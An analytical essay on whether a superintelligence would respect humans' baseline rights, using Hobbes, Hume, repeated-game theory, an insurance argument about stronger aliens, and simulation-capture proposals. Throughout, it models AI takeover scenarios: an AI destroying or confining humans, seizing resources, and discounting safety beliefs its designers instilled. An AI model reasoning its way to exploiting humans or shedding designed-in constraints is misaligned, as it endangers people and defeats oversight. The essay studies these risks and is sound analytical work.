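# Whether baseline rights and cooperation can be stable between agents of very different capability

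## The proposal and the concepts needed to judge it

Baseline rights are a short list of protections, such as not being destroyed, that every covered being has, however strong or weak it is. Inside a country, police and courts uphold such protections. Where there is no higher authority, a protection lasts only as long as those who could violate it hold back. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at almost everything. Some writers on artificial intelligence believe that even a superintelligence would grant baseline rights to humans and other sentient beings (beings that can feel), because doing so would make the superintelligence itself safer. The essay *Minds Rights* instead calls on people to establish rights for all minds, human and AI, partly to prevent conflict between the two.

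"Strong" and "weak" are relative terms in this debate. A strong agent could defeat a weak agent at little cost to itself, and the capability gap between them is how far one exceeds the other in its power to get what it wants, by force or by other means. An army that is strong against a village may be weak against an empire. The proposal depends on a superintelligence seeing itself in the army's position:

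1. A superintelligence wants to survive.
2. It cannot be sure that it is the strongest agent there is, or that it will stay so.
3. If powerful agents in general kept a rule that protects the weak, the rule would protect the superintelligence whenever it turned out to be the weaker party.
4. It therefore adopts the rule and keeps it towards those weaker than itself.

We can expect an AI to want to survive while assuming very little about its character. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on AI systems whose goals differ from ours, argues that such systems would seek autonomy because it gives them the best chance of reaching their goals. The same reasoning applies to survival. But it makes survival a means to those goals, so an agent that could finish its work quickly, or leave it to a successor, might place little value on surviving.

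Uncertainty about being the strongest is hard to deny, but by itself it gives an agent little reason to follow the rule. The argument works only if the chance of meeting a stronger agent is large enough, and the meeting soon enough, to outweigh what the agent gives up by following the rule today.

The weakest step is from 3 to 4, because an agent can want a rule to exist without wanting to follow it. A purely selfish superintelligence would most like to do as it pleases with weaker agents while every stronger agent spares the weak. Something has to connect how it treats the weak with how others treat it, and most of the disagreement over the proposal is about whether such a connection exists.

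People who discuss the idea also tend to conflate three claims that need separate arguments. The first is that the rule would be stable, meaning that once agents keep it, none of them gains by dropping it. The second is that a superintelligence would choose it. This doesn't follow from the first, just as we can't predict which side of the road a country will drive on from stability alone, because both conventions are stable. The third is that the rule would cover humans and other sentient beings. Ten AI systems could choose a stable rule of respecting one another's rights and still treat everything else on the planet, including us, as raw material.

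### Hobbes and Hume on unequal parties

The worry that justice needs some equality of power is much older than AI. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes grants that some people are stronger or quicker than others, but thinks the differences are too small to make anyone safe. Even "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. For Hobbes, this rough equality causes war but also gives everyone a reason to end it. People who want the same thing become enemies because any of them might win a fight. But any of them might also die in one, so the fear of death, along with the wish for a comfortable life, inclines them to peace, and reason then suggests terms they can agree on.

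Hobbes's case for restraint depends on the equality he assumes, as he admits in *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, a later chapter of the same book. He argues that people give up their natural claim to rule over everyone else because they cannot enforce it. A man of "power irresistible" would have had no reason to give up that claim and could have ruled the rest at his own discretion. Hobbes's only actual example of such power is God. Defenders of the proposal can reply that a superintelligence would be irresistible to humans but not to everything it might ever meet, so in that larger setting it would remain in the condition Hobbes describes for ordinary people.

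That reply creates a problem for the proposal. The fear of a stronger rival, which is meant to produce mercy, could just as well produce a race for resources, with the weak among the first things seized. In the thirteenth chapter of Leviathan, Hobbes says the most reasonable way for a frightened man to secure himself is "anticipation", which means mastering everyone he can, by force or cunning, until he sees no other power big enough to endanger him. He adds that people who would happily live within modest bounds must expand as well, or they will not last long against those who enjoy conquest. A defender of the proposal therefore has to show that the superintelligence has something to fear, and also explain why mercy would protect it better than anticipation would.

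A century later, David Hume took up the unequal case in the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagines rational creatures living among us who are so inferior in body and mind that they can never resist us or make us feel their resentment, whatever we do to them. Hume thinks that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They could hold no property against us, since "our permission is the only tenure" by which they keep anything. In his general theory, rules of justice exist because they are useful to those who live under them. He argues that rules restraining our power over these creatures would be useless, because exercising a power so firmly established would never cause us any inconvenience.

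Unlike a baseline right, gentle treatment lasts only as long as the strong agent's kind feelings, and a superintelligence may not have such feelings. Hume's theory leaves the weak to the kindness of the strong, which is how he describes animals' relation to humans. But he also says that Europeans, tempted by their superiority to imagine themselves in the same relation to the Indians, threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity", so kindness failed along with justice.

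Hume's remaining example, women, is more hopeful. Men, when united, have had the bodily force in every country to keep women without property, yet women commonly manage to break up the men's "confederacy" and share in the rights of society. So a weak party can gain rights if the strong fail to act together. Hume also thinks that justice spreads from families to societies, and from one society to its neighbours, as people deal with each other more and discover how useful the rules are. But it spreads only as far as it is useful, so a being with nothing to offer and no means of doing harm could be left out.

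### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show more exactly when restraint benefits an agent. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get the credit for discovering it, and in 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last substantially revised in October 2025) gives 5, 3, 1 and 0 as the common payoffs. Suppose two agents, A and B, can each cooperate, which here means leaving the other's possessions alone, or defect, which means raiding them. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

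| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by raiding and 3 by cooperating. If B raids, A gets 1 by raiding and 0 by cooperating. Raiding is better for A either way, and the same goes for B, so both raid and get 1 each instead of 3. Mutual raiding is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation isn't one, although both agents prefer it to mutual raiding. These payoffs illustrate the gap between premises 3 and 4, since each agent wants the rule against raiding to exist but does better by breaking it.

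Repeated meetings can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose two agents meet repeatedly, with no known last meeting. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period, and it is near 1 for patient agents. (It can also stand for the probability of another meeting, which hardly changes the mathematics.) Suppose also that each agent cooperates until the other raids and then raids forever, a strategy called grim. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always cooperates gets 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, for a total of 30. An agent that raids gets 5 at once and 1 in every later period, for a discounted total of 14. With a discount factor of 0.3, the totals are about 4.3 for cooperating and 5.4 for raiding, so raiding is better. The totals are equal at a discount factor of 0.5.

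The 1 per period that follows the breakdown is the fallback payoff, meaning what an agent gets if cooperation ends for good. It matters as much as patience. Write *f* for the fallback payoff and keep the other numbers as they are, and restraint pays only if

discount factor ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − *f*).

The threshold is 0.5 when *f* is 1 and about 0.67 when *f* is 2. Once *f* reaches 3, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. A capability gap can raise *f* this far. A strong agent that can take what the weak have and live just as well without their cooperation has a fallback payoff of 3 or more, so making it more patient does not help the weak.

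A threat must also be one that its maker would carry out. Suppose a weak agent vows to blow up itself and everything around it if anyone attacks. If the strong agent believes this and stays away, neither gains by changing its plan, so the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium. But if the attack did come, the weak agent might prefer to surrender, and a strong agent that knows this will attack. Reinhard Selten's stricter notion, subgame-perfect equilibrium, excludes such bluffs. It requires that no party gain by changing its own strategy at any point the game could reach, including points the parties never expect to reach. Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* shows that cooperation in the endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma can meet this standard. Grim meets it when the agents are patient enough. After a raid, each expects the other to keep raiding, so its best response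 is to raid too.

Cooperation unravels if both players know which round will be the last. In that round neither has future cooperation to protect, so both raid. Both can foresee this, so they also raid in the round before, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this can happen even without a fixed end date. If the players know from the outset that the chance of further dealings will fall to a low level and stay there, they can work out when raiding becomes advantageous, and cooperation unravels backwards from that point. A weak agent would be in this position if its usefulness to a strong one were shrinking on a schedule both could foresee. The argument relies on the strong assumption that the players are certain of each other's rationality and of each other's certainty. In long games with a fixed end, real people mostly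 cooperate until the final few rounds, and a small doubt about whether the other player is strictly rational can be enough to make cooperation sensible. It is unclear how reassuring this is, since a superintelligence might have fewer such doubts than we do.

### Self-enforcing does not mean fair

Hobbes held that where there is no common power there is no law, and a superintelligence stronger than every state would have no court above it. Its respect for anyone's rights would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps the arrangement because it benefits from doing so, with no outside authority to compel it. In Telser's (1980) *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, a party stops if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. In the table, the immediate gain from a raid is 2 and the gain from continued peace is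 2 in every later period, which again gives the threshold of 0.5. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) modelled unwritten agreements between a firm and an employee as a repeated game and found that the basic requirement is a large enough surplus: the relationship must produce sufficiently more than the parties could jointly get if it ended. Whether a right is self-enforcing therefore depends not on what the victim deserves but on whether the violator would lose more than it gained by violating it.

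Very unequal arrangements can pass this test. Suppose B always cooperates, A alternates between cooperating and raiding, and any departure from this pattern sets off raiding forever. A averages 4 per round and B averages 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, B's best moment to break away is a round in which A is cooperating. Even then, B would get a discounted total of 14 by breaking away and about 15.8 by staying, so B stays.

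A general result, the folk theorem, covers such cases. In the version given in the online textbook chapter *Repeated Games*, if two players are patient enough, a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists for any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than its minimax payoff. The minimax payoff is the lowest level to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as it can. In the table it is 1 for both agents. A wider capability gap lowers the weak agent's minimax payoff, perhaps as far as destruction, and then almost any treatment better than destruction can be part of a stable outcome. Such outcomes include serfdom as well as a treaty between equals. Permanent mutual raiding is also stable, since it is an equilibrium of the repeated game at every discount factor. A proof that baseline rights could be stable therefore shows only that they are one of many possible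 outcomes, and a further argument is needed to explain why a superintelligence would choose them.

Hume's creatures had no claim to justice because mistreating them caused the strong no inconvenience. Each mechanism that writers have suggested is an attempt to find some inconvenience after all:

- Fear of stronger agents: a strong agent treats the weak well so that any stronger agent it meets will treat it well, which is the insurance argument.
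- Simulated tests and correlated decisions: the agent may be inside a test run by someone more powerful, or may take its own choice as evidence of what similar agents choose.
- Pacts among powerful agents: several strong parties, none able to defeat all the others, agree on limits that also shelter the weak.
- Retaliation: the weak can do enough damage, alone or together, to make an attack a bad bargain.
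- Trade: weak agents who keep what they produce yield more over time than a single seizure would.
- Legal rights: humans and AI systems gain enough from a shared legal order that neither side wants to strike first, an idea of Salib and Goldstein's that *Beyond Control* summarises.
- Binding commitments: the parties tie their own hands before the balance of power shifts.

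## Treating the weak well as insurance against stronger agents

In the insurance argument, a superintelligence spares humans, who can do little for it in return, so that a stronger agent it meets later will spare it. Some defenders of the argument call this vertical reciprocity because the benefits pass from stronger agents to weaker ones, whereas ordinary reciprocity is between two parties who can each help or hurt the other.

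The threat comes mostly from beyond Earth. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so other civilizations may have built superintelligences long before us. Defenders also argue that an agent that knows nothing about its place among all agents should reason as if it had been picked at random from them, and conclude that it is probably somewhere in the middle. An AI that finds it can expand quickly should also expect that others can.

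The agents need no treaty or contact, because each can see that the others face the same threat from stronger agents and can work out alone which rule would protect it best. Defenders of this argument think the rule has to cover agents at every level of power. If some AIs formed an alliance only for agents above a certain level, a stronger group could set the level higher and exclude them. If they grouped by shared goals and fought for supremacy, only one group could win, and any given agent would probably be in a losing one. An alliance that protects every agent has the largest pool of possible members, so defenders conclude that it is the safest one to be in.

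The argument so far explains why an agent would want such an alliance to exist, but not why a stronger agent would care how a superintelligence had treated humans.

### A chain of civilizations

A simple model gives a reason for the strong to treat the weak well. Civilization B discovers a weaker civilization, A, and their interests conflict. B can be selfish and take what it wants, or be considerate and do what is best for the two of them together. A cannot retaliate.

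| | Strong party is considerate | Strong party is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Strong party gets | 2 | 3 |
| Weak party gets | 2 | 0 |

Later C, which is stronger than B, discovers B and faces the same choice. Then D discovers C, and so on without end. Every civilization after the first is therefore the strong party once and then the weak party once. If all of them are selfish, each gets 3 and then 0, for a total of 3. If all of them are considerate, each gets 2 both times, for a total of 4.

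Universal selfishness is an equilibrium even though everyone would prefer the alternative. If D will exploit C whatever C does, C loses 1 by sparing B and gains nothing.

The model has another equilibrium, in which each civilization treats another the way that one treated those below it. B has no record to judge A by, so it begins by sparing A. C sees that B spared A, so it spares B. If B had exploited A, it would have got 3 followed by 0, which is worse than 2 followed by 2. In this equilibrium, even a selfish agent has a reason to treat the weak well, because how others treat it depends on how it treated them.

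Punishment is unusually easy in this setting because the punisher gains from it immediately. C gets 3 by exploiting B and only 2 by sparing it, so the same incentive that puts the weak in danger also makes C's threat to punish their exploiters believable. By contrast, a country's threat to impose a trade embargo may be a bluff, because the country usually suffers from the embargo too.

The rule has a flaw if civilizations apply it literally, as Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998) point out for a game with the same structure in *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*. Suppose B has exploited A. The rule tells C to exploit B. But D will look only at what C did to B, see exploitation, and exploit C. C would then get 3, when it could have gotten 4 by not exploiting B. So C doesn't exploit B, and B, foreseeing this, has no reason to fear C. Copying one's predecessor is a Nash equilibrium,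 but it is not subgame-perfect.

Research on indirect reciprocity, in which agents reward those who have treated third parties well, suggests fixing this by separating justified harm from unjustified harm. D thinks worse of C for exploiting B only if B had done nothing to deserve it. C then gets 3 by punishing B, keeps its good reputation, and gets 2 from D later. Its total of 5 is more than the 4 it would get by sparing B, so it carries out the threat.

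The grim strategy is a cruder repair. It is also subgame-perfect, but a single act of exploitation anywhere in the chain ends protection for all later civilizations, however well they behave.

Under the repaired rule, a superintelligence that judged humans by how they treat weaker beings would look at how they treat animals, and might decide that it could exploit humans without damaging its own record.

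### When restraint pays

The model has a stronger civilization arriving every time and always acting on the record. Without those assumptions, restraint pays a selfish agent only if

p × q × d × L ≥ c.

- *p* is the chance that the agent will meet a stronger one.
- *q* is the chance that the stronger agent knows the record and acts on it.
- *d* is the discount factor, applied to the whole wait until the meeting.
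- *L* is what the agent loses if the stronger one treats it selfishly.
- *c* is what restraint towards the weak costs now.

In the table, *c* is 1 and *L* is 2, so an agent should hold back only if p × q × d is at least one half. For an agent with a 90% chance of meeting a stronger one, an 80% chance that its record will count, and a discount factor of 0.9, the product is 0.648, so it should hold back. If the chance that its record will count drops to 60%, the product is 0.486 and it should exploit the weak.

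The quantity *q* is how much a good record raises an agent's chance of being spared. If 70% of stronger agents would spare an agent with a good record and 30% would spare one with a bad record, then *q* is 0.4. Some stronger agents might spare everyone, and others might spare no one. Neither kind gives a superintelligence a reason to behave well, because its record makes no difference to them. The incentive would therefore disappear if all stronger agents spared everyone, just as it would if they all spared no one.

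In the table, the strong party gives up a third of what it could have had. Baseline rights might require it to give up much less. Suppose a superintelligence that controls the solar system could leave humans alive and unharmed by giving up a millionth of its resources, and that a hostile stronger agent would take everything it has. Then *L* is 1, *c* is 0.000001, and p × q × d need only reach one in a million. The superintelligence could think it very unlikely that sparing humans would protect it from a stronger agent and still have reason to spare them. Most of the argument's appeal comes from this case.

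Discounting can cancel the advantage if the meeting with a stronger agent is far off. An agent that discounts the future by a thousandth of a percent a year values a payoff a million years away at about 1/22,000 of its face value. With the figures in the table, it would have no selfish reason for restraint even if it were certain to meet a stronger agent then. With the undemanding baseline, restraint would be worthwhile only if p × q were at least about 2%. If the meeting were two million years away, even certainty would not be enough. Some superintelligences may not discount the future at all, which would avoid the problem, but a defender of the insurance argument has to assume this.

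The same formula limits how much protection the argument can provide, because an agent will give up at most p × q × d × L. If it puts p × q × d at one in ten thousand, it will give up at most a ten-thousandth of what it has. That might keep humans alive on a small part of what they once controlled, and some defenders accept that an uncertain AI would do only about this much.

Critics reply that restraint takes more than land and energy, because a strong agent also has to deal with the weak, keep them from doing damage, and perhaps stop them from building a second superintelligence. One objection is that including humanity in an alliance could take more from some agents than humanity would ever give back. As stated, this misses the point, because the benefit is supposed to come from stronger agents and humans need contribute nothing. But all these burdens should be counted in *c*. If guarding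 humans took a thousandth of the agent's resources instead of a millionth, the required probability would be a thousand times higher.

### An agent that knows it is the strongest

Suppose there are only five civilizations, A to E from weakest to strongest, and all of them know the full ranking. E has nobody to fear, so it exploits D. D can foresee that a good record won't protect it from E, so it exploits C. C expects the same from D and exploits B, and B likewise exploits A, which has nobody weaker to exploit. The same backward reasoning undoes cooperation in a repeated game with a known last round.

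In any finite population some agent is the strongest, so the insurance argument works only if that agent doesn't know it is the strongest. Defenders think it couldn't know. To be certain, a superintelligence would have to solve Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations in such a large and old universe. Perhaps nobody is there, or others are very far away, or they are so advanced that we can't recognise what they do. The superintelligence would also have to rule out that it is living in a simulation run by something stronger.

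But the rule holds only if stronger agents share this doubt. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of meeting a stronger one, and half of the stronger agents it might meet are confident that nobody is above them and so ignore records. Without discounting, *q* is then at most 0.5 and p × q at most 0.45, so with the values in the table this agent exploits the weak too. Slightly weaker agents now have more agents above them who ignore records, which lowers *q* for them as well. Confidence among the strongest agents can therefore lead weaker ones to exploit, even if most agents have no idea where they rank.

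The best reply is again that baseline rights take few resources to provide. If an agent puts the chance of ever meeting a superior at one in a thousand, that is still far above the one-in-a-million threshold, provided *q* and *d* are near 1. The agent would lose this reason to grant the rights only if it were nearly certain that it would never meet a superior, and it is hard to be that certain about the contents of the whole reachable universe.

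Defenders of this argument concede that it fails under some solutions to Fermi's paradox. If intelligent life almost never arises, and the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, a superintelligence could reasonably ignore the risk of meeting a stronger agent. But a nearly empty universe would also contain few weak civilizations to accommodate, so both the chance of needing restraint and the total sacrifice it required would be lower.

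This argument protects the weak only if the strong agent believes it might meet a stronger one, whether or not stronger aliens exist. If a superintelligence is convinced that it is alone and kills everyone on Earth, aliens punishing it a million years later would not help the people it killed. For this reason, some defenders suggest building AI systems with a fixed expectation of meeting stronger agents. That might help for as long as the expectation lasted. But an AI able to examine its own beliefs could notice that its designers had instilled this one to protect themselves, and give it less weight.

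### What a stronger agent can find out

The judge in this arrangement may arrive a million years after the conduct it is supposed to judge. Economists have studied a smaller version of this problem in overlapping-generations games, in which each player deals first with the player before it and then with the player after it. In the usual example, pensions, workers support the retired, who can't pay them back, and hope that the next generation will do the same for them. Hammond (1975), in *Charity*, showed that selfish generations can sustain such a scheme if each makes its support depend on what earlier generations did. The worker is in civilization C's position and the pensioner in B's, because the worker alone decides whether to help and any reward comes from someone else.

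Hammond's result depends on how far back each generation's knowledge goes. Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, found that with even mild limits on that knowledge, no equilibrium without randomised choices can support the transfers.

We can see why by supposing that each civilization knows only the last two acts in the chain. When F decides what to do with E, it knows what E did to D and what D did to C. F would gain by considering D's act only if G, which will later judge F, also considered it. But G can see only what F did to E and what E did to D, so F's prospects are the same whatever D did, and F ignores it. Every civilization reasons this way, so they all judge by the latest act alone. The same reasoning then applies to that act. F would gain by responding to what E did to D only if G cared about it, but G now cares only about what F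 does to E. So F ignores E's record as well and exploits E. Any longer memory with a fixed limit leads to the same result in more steps.

Cooperation can still survive if F is exactly indifferent between sparing and exploiting E, because F can then base its choice on E's record. Bhaskar shows that randomised strategies of this kind can sustain transfers even when agents know very little. But if each agent's payoffs vary slightly and at random, the exact indifference is lost and nobody gives anything. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, extended this result to a wide class of games in which one party moves at a time and at most one player can see far into the past. The chain of civilizations meets the first condition, since only the strong party ever acts. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping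 Generations Games with Limited Observability*, likewise found that in certain classes of games cooperation fails when newcomers see only recent history.

These results are a problem for the rule that separates justified from unjustified harm. To know whether E was right to exploit D, a judge must know whether D had wronged C, which may depend on what C had done to B. There is no fixed limit on how much history a judge may need to apply the rule.

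Superintelligences might be able to provide a reliable record of how they have treated weaker agents. They could live very long and keep complete records, and defenders of the argument suggest that they would also build networks of investigators and use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a claim without revealing anything else. Cryptography can show that nobody has altered a record since it was made, but not that the record was accurate in the first place.

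Bhaskar and colleagues doubt that communication would solve the problem in their setting. They point out that passing on no information is also an equilibrium, and that the owner of a firm whose value depended on its history would tell buyers whichever history made it most valuable. A superintelligence facing a stronger one has an even better reason to lie, and if it has destroyed everyone weaker, there are no witnesses. But a population of living, healthy humans would be hard to fake at short notice, so keeping us alive would give a superintelligence about the best evidence of good conduct it could offer. Our survival would still reveal little about how it had treated others, or whether they had deserved it.

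Agents can sometimes cooperate with less detailed information. In an example from Bhaskar and colleagues, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the previous player 2. Each player knows only how many of the last two players cooperated, and cooperates only if both did. A player who learns that just one did can't tell which one refused. If it was the immediate predecessor, cooperating won't get the next player to cooperate, because that player will also count only one cooperator. A player who thinks this likely enough will refuse, which makes the threat to punish a refusal credible. But after one refusal, cooperation never restarts.

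Cooperation is easier where conduct is public. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025) describes evolutionary contests that included a strategy that reasons about other agents' minds. Indirect reciprocity emerged even among agents who met only once, as long as others could observe the meeting. That condition is hard to meet among civilizations separated by light years.

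### Whether agents would settle on the rule

Even with perfect information, universal selfishness remains an equilibrium, so defenders have to explain why agents would end up in the better one. They answer that once enough agents follow the rule, the others gain by joining them.

The share of stronger agents who must follow the rule depends on how much an agent gives up by treating weaker agents well. Suppose that meeting a stronger agent is certain, that nobody discounts the future, and that stronger agents either follow the rule or always exploit. In the original model, a considerate agent then expects 2 + 1.2 = 3.2 if 60% of stronger agents follow the rule, but only 2.8 if 40% do. A selfish agent gets 3 in both cases, so the tipping point is one half. Agents who learn from experience will become more considerate if the share starts above half and more selfish if it starts below half, even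 though everyone prefers the considerate equilibrium.

If the baseline takes a millionth of an agent's resources, the tipping point falls to one follower in a million, which a population could reach by accident. This is a good reply for agents that can watch one another, but civilizations that have never met have to guess how many of the others follow the rule. Some defenders think an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about the others' choices. This is called superrationality, and it needs a separate defence.

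Hammond thought it reasonable to assume that players would see that the better equilibrium was in their interest and coordinate on it. Offerman and colleagues tested his pension game on 77 people recruited at Tilburg University. Each player in turn chose whether to support the player before. Players earned 50 guilders if they both gave and received support, 30 if they did neither, 70 if they only received it, and 15 if they only gave it. After each choice there was a 90% chance that another player would follow, and everyone could see all the earlier choices. An equilibrium in which everyone gave support therefore existed.

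Players gave support in only 5 of 31 choices. When the researchers asked for complete strategies, 28 of 39 people wrote that they would always refuse, and 2 made their support depend on what earlier players had done. Giving support was a mistake in that population, since those who gave it earned 15 guilders on average, compared with about 37 for those who refused.

Other groups first read advice from an earlier participant, who told them to give support as long as everyone before them had done so, to refuse otherwise, and why this would be in everyone's interest. Support rose to 11 of 30 choices, an only marginally significant difference, and 16 of 38 people still planned to refuse whatever happened. When the researchers used a computer to combine the written strategies in random orders, support in these groups began at 37% but fell to 7%, below the roughly 18% at which it stayed without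 the advice. It fell because everyone following the advice refused from then on once an unconditional refuser turned up. People who devised their own conditional strategies were usually more forgiving, but most of them would not support anyone if they had to go first.

This experiment was small and gave each person only one turn, and a superintelligence would understand the game better than they did. That might not change much, though, because refusing is the correct response when everyone else refuses. *Transfers and reciprocity in overlapping generations experiments* found more generosity. Players made fairly large voluntary transfers, but the amounts hardly depended on whether later generations could monitor what earlier ones had given. The players apparently had reasons other than insurance for being generous, and a selfish superintelligence might not share those reasons.

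### Ruthless expanders

The share of the strongest agents that follow the rule matters more than the share of all agents that do, because the strongest will decide how weaker agents are treated. Some critics suspect that the two shares would differ. They imagine two civilizations that start out the same, but one spends resources accommodating weaker neighbours while the other seizes whatever it can. It isn't obvious that the considerate one would be stronger when they met. If it were usually weaker, most of the strongest agents would never have followed the rule, and *q* would be low for everyone below them.

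How much restraint weakens a civilization against a ruthless rival depends on whether it takes up a fixed share of resources or slows growth. A civilization that sets aside a millionth of what it has, and otherwise grows as fast as its rival, stays a millionth smaller. That difference would hardly ever decide a war. But if restraint reduces its growth from 2% to 1.9% a century, a rival that started at the same size will be about 2.7 times as large after a thousand centuries. Expanding around inhabited planets, or asking permission before using a star, could slow growth in this way.

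Defenders reply that considerate agents don't have to be slow. They could put growth and defence first, keep the weak safe in small protected areas, and leave grander projects until later. When they met other considerate agents they could share knowledge and resources, whereas ruthless agents would have to fight or guard against everyone they met, including each other. The gains from cooperation could then outweigh the losses from restraint. This is plausible, but it assumes that considerate agents can recognise one another, and a ruthless agent would gain by pretending to be considerate. The protection would also be very limited, because a civilization racing its rivals would have a strong incentive to make the protected areas as small as it could while still being seen as considerate.

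### Stronger agents with other demands

Several replies so far have relied on the claim that an agent gives up little by respecting baseline rights. If a one-in-a-million chance of meeting the right kind of stronger agent is enough reason to respect those rights, then doubts about aliens, records and equilibria hardly matter. But an agent that takes such small chances seriously has to consider other small chances too.

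A stronger agent might want something else from newcomers. It might value them for the resources they bring, and so prefer one that had seized everything within reach. It might think humans were likely to build a dangerous rival, and blame the superintelligence for leaving them free to do it. It might care about animals and object to an AI that had protected the species that farms them. Let *r* be the chance that the superintelligence meets an agent that would treat it selfishly because it had spared humans. The condition becomes

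(p × q − r) × d × L ≥ c.

Suppose *d* and *L* are both 1 and *c* is a millionth. If p × q is three in a million and *r* is zero, restraint is worthwhile. If *r* is 2.5 in a million, the difference is half a millionth, which is less than *c*, so restraint is no longer worthwhile. Nobody knows how to estimate chances this small as accurately as the calculation requires. When p × q is around one half, strange possibilities of this size make no difference. The objection therefore applies where the insurance argument otherwise looks safest, when the baseline requires very little and the agent is very doubtful.

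A defender can answer that these possibilities aren't equally likely. Almost every agent has someone above it, and so has a reason to want the weak protected, while the rival demands come from particular tastes that point in different directions and may largely cancel out. I find this only partly convincing as a matter of logic, because

 the demands that count are those of the strongest agents, which have the least reason to fear anyone and the most freedom to indulge a particular taste.

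A better answer for the defender is that destroying humans may be irreversible, while a superintelligence that spares them can change its mind when it learns more about what stronger agents want. An uncertain agent should therefore wait, as long as it loses little by waiting. But this is a stronger reason to keep humans in existence than to give them rights, because an agent that only wants to keep its options open could confine a small number of humans, or store enough information to recreate them later.

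## Arguments from simulation and correlated decisions

The insurance argument depends on a meeting that may be a million years away, with a stranger who must somehow find out how a superintelligence has behaved. Neither problem arises if the stronger agent is already watching. An AI that has just taken over the world might be in a computer simulation run by someone who wants to see how it treats the humans there. That person would have a complete record of its conduct and could reward it immediately.

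Rolf Nelson proposed in 2007 that people should create this doubt deliberately. According to Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), Nelson promised that if humanity built a friendly AI, it would simulate the hostile AIs that might have arisen instead and switch off any that destroyed the simulated humans. A real hostile AI might then leave humanity alone because it couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation. Matolcsi (2024) notes in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that the idea also appears briefly in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture".

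Turchin thinks a hostile AI could doubt that a friendly AI would ever exist or be able to model its rivals. His essay addresses future AIs and offers them about forty reasons to spare humanity. In one, the AI is inside an unknown number of nested simulations, so it can never be sure that nobody is testing it. He estimates that publishing the essay improves humanity's chance of survival by about one percent.

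In Matolcsi's more detailed version of the test, humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its goals, and goes on to control a large part of the universe. Humanity then simulates many societies that are about to build advanced AI. When an AI takes over one of them, it passes the test if it prevents other dangerous AIs from arising, leaves the humans unharmed, and alters its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do all this before it becomes clever enough to work out whether its world is real. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe, and one that fails gets at most a computer to run on.

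### The condition for sparing humans

Let *s* be the chance that the AI is in such a simulation, *r* the reward for sparing the humans there, and *e* what sparing them would cost it in reality. If the AI gets nothing for failing the test, and resources inside the simulation have no value to it, its choice looks like this:

| | In a simulation | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Spares humans | *r* | −*e* |
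| Destroys humans | 0 | 0 |

Sparing humans is therefore the better choice if

s × r > (1 − s) × e.

If the AI could gain ten planets or lose one by sparing humans, it should spare them when *s* is more than 1/11, or about 9%. At 20%, it expects to gain 2 planets and lose 0.8. At 5%, it expects to gain 0.5 and lose 0.95, so it should destroy the humans.

The chance of being in a simulation depends on how many civilizations succeed in building a friendly AI and what they do afterwards. Suppose a share *p* of them succeed and each success simulates *N* takeovers, while each failure produces one real takeover. An AI that has just taken over should then set *s* at pN / (pN + 1 − p), and the condition becomes

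p × N × r > (1 − p) × e.

*N* × *r* is the total that each successful civilization gives away. If one civilization in ten succeeds, each success must give more than 9 planets for every planet that a real AI gives up. If one in a hundred succeeds, it must give more than 99. Dividing the total differently among the simulations doesn't change this, because a million rewards of ten planets have the same expected value as one reward of ten million planets. Lucius Bushnaq argued similarly in the comments on Matolcsi's post that a side with only a small chance of winning can expect to bargain for only a small share. Matolcsi agrees that, for an AI that calculates this way, the amount given matters more than the number of simulations. He would still run many simulations because he thinks a high chance of being in one would sway other kinds of AI more.

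An AI that wanted only to survive would be easier to persuade. Matolcsi suggests giving such an AI a 50% chance of survival outside the simulation if it spares humans, and at most 25% if it doesn't. If the AI thinks it would survive in reality whatever it chose, and that there is a 40% chance it is in a simulation, then sparing humans gives it an 80% chance of surviving overall, and destroying them gives it at most 70%.

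### What leaving Earth its sunlight would cost

If the AI wants the Sun's energy, we can calculate the smallest sacrifice that would leave humans a habitable planet. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so at Earth's distance its light is spread over a sphere with a radius of 149.6 million kilometres. Earth, with a radius of 6,371 kilometres, blocks a disc of that light. The disc's share of the sphere is

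πR² / 4πD² = (6,371 / 299,200,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Suppose simulators would reward an AI with a millionth of the output of a star like the Sun. The AI should then leave Earth its light if it thinks there is more than about a one in 2,200 chance that it is in their simulation. At one in a thousand, it expects to gain ten parts in ten billion and lose 4.5. At one in ten thousand, it expects to gain only one part, so it should take the light.

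Critics of the hope that an AI would spare humans because they need so few resources point out that the AI would still have to give something up. If *s* × *r* is zero, any positive *e* is too much. A superintelligence that can always use more energy has a use for the last ten-billionth, and its wealth gives it no reason to leave that for humans. The small size of the sacrifice matters only because it means a weak reason to spare humans could be enough.

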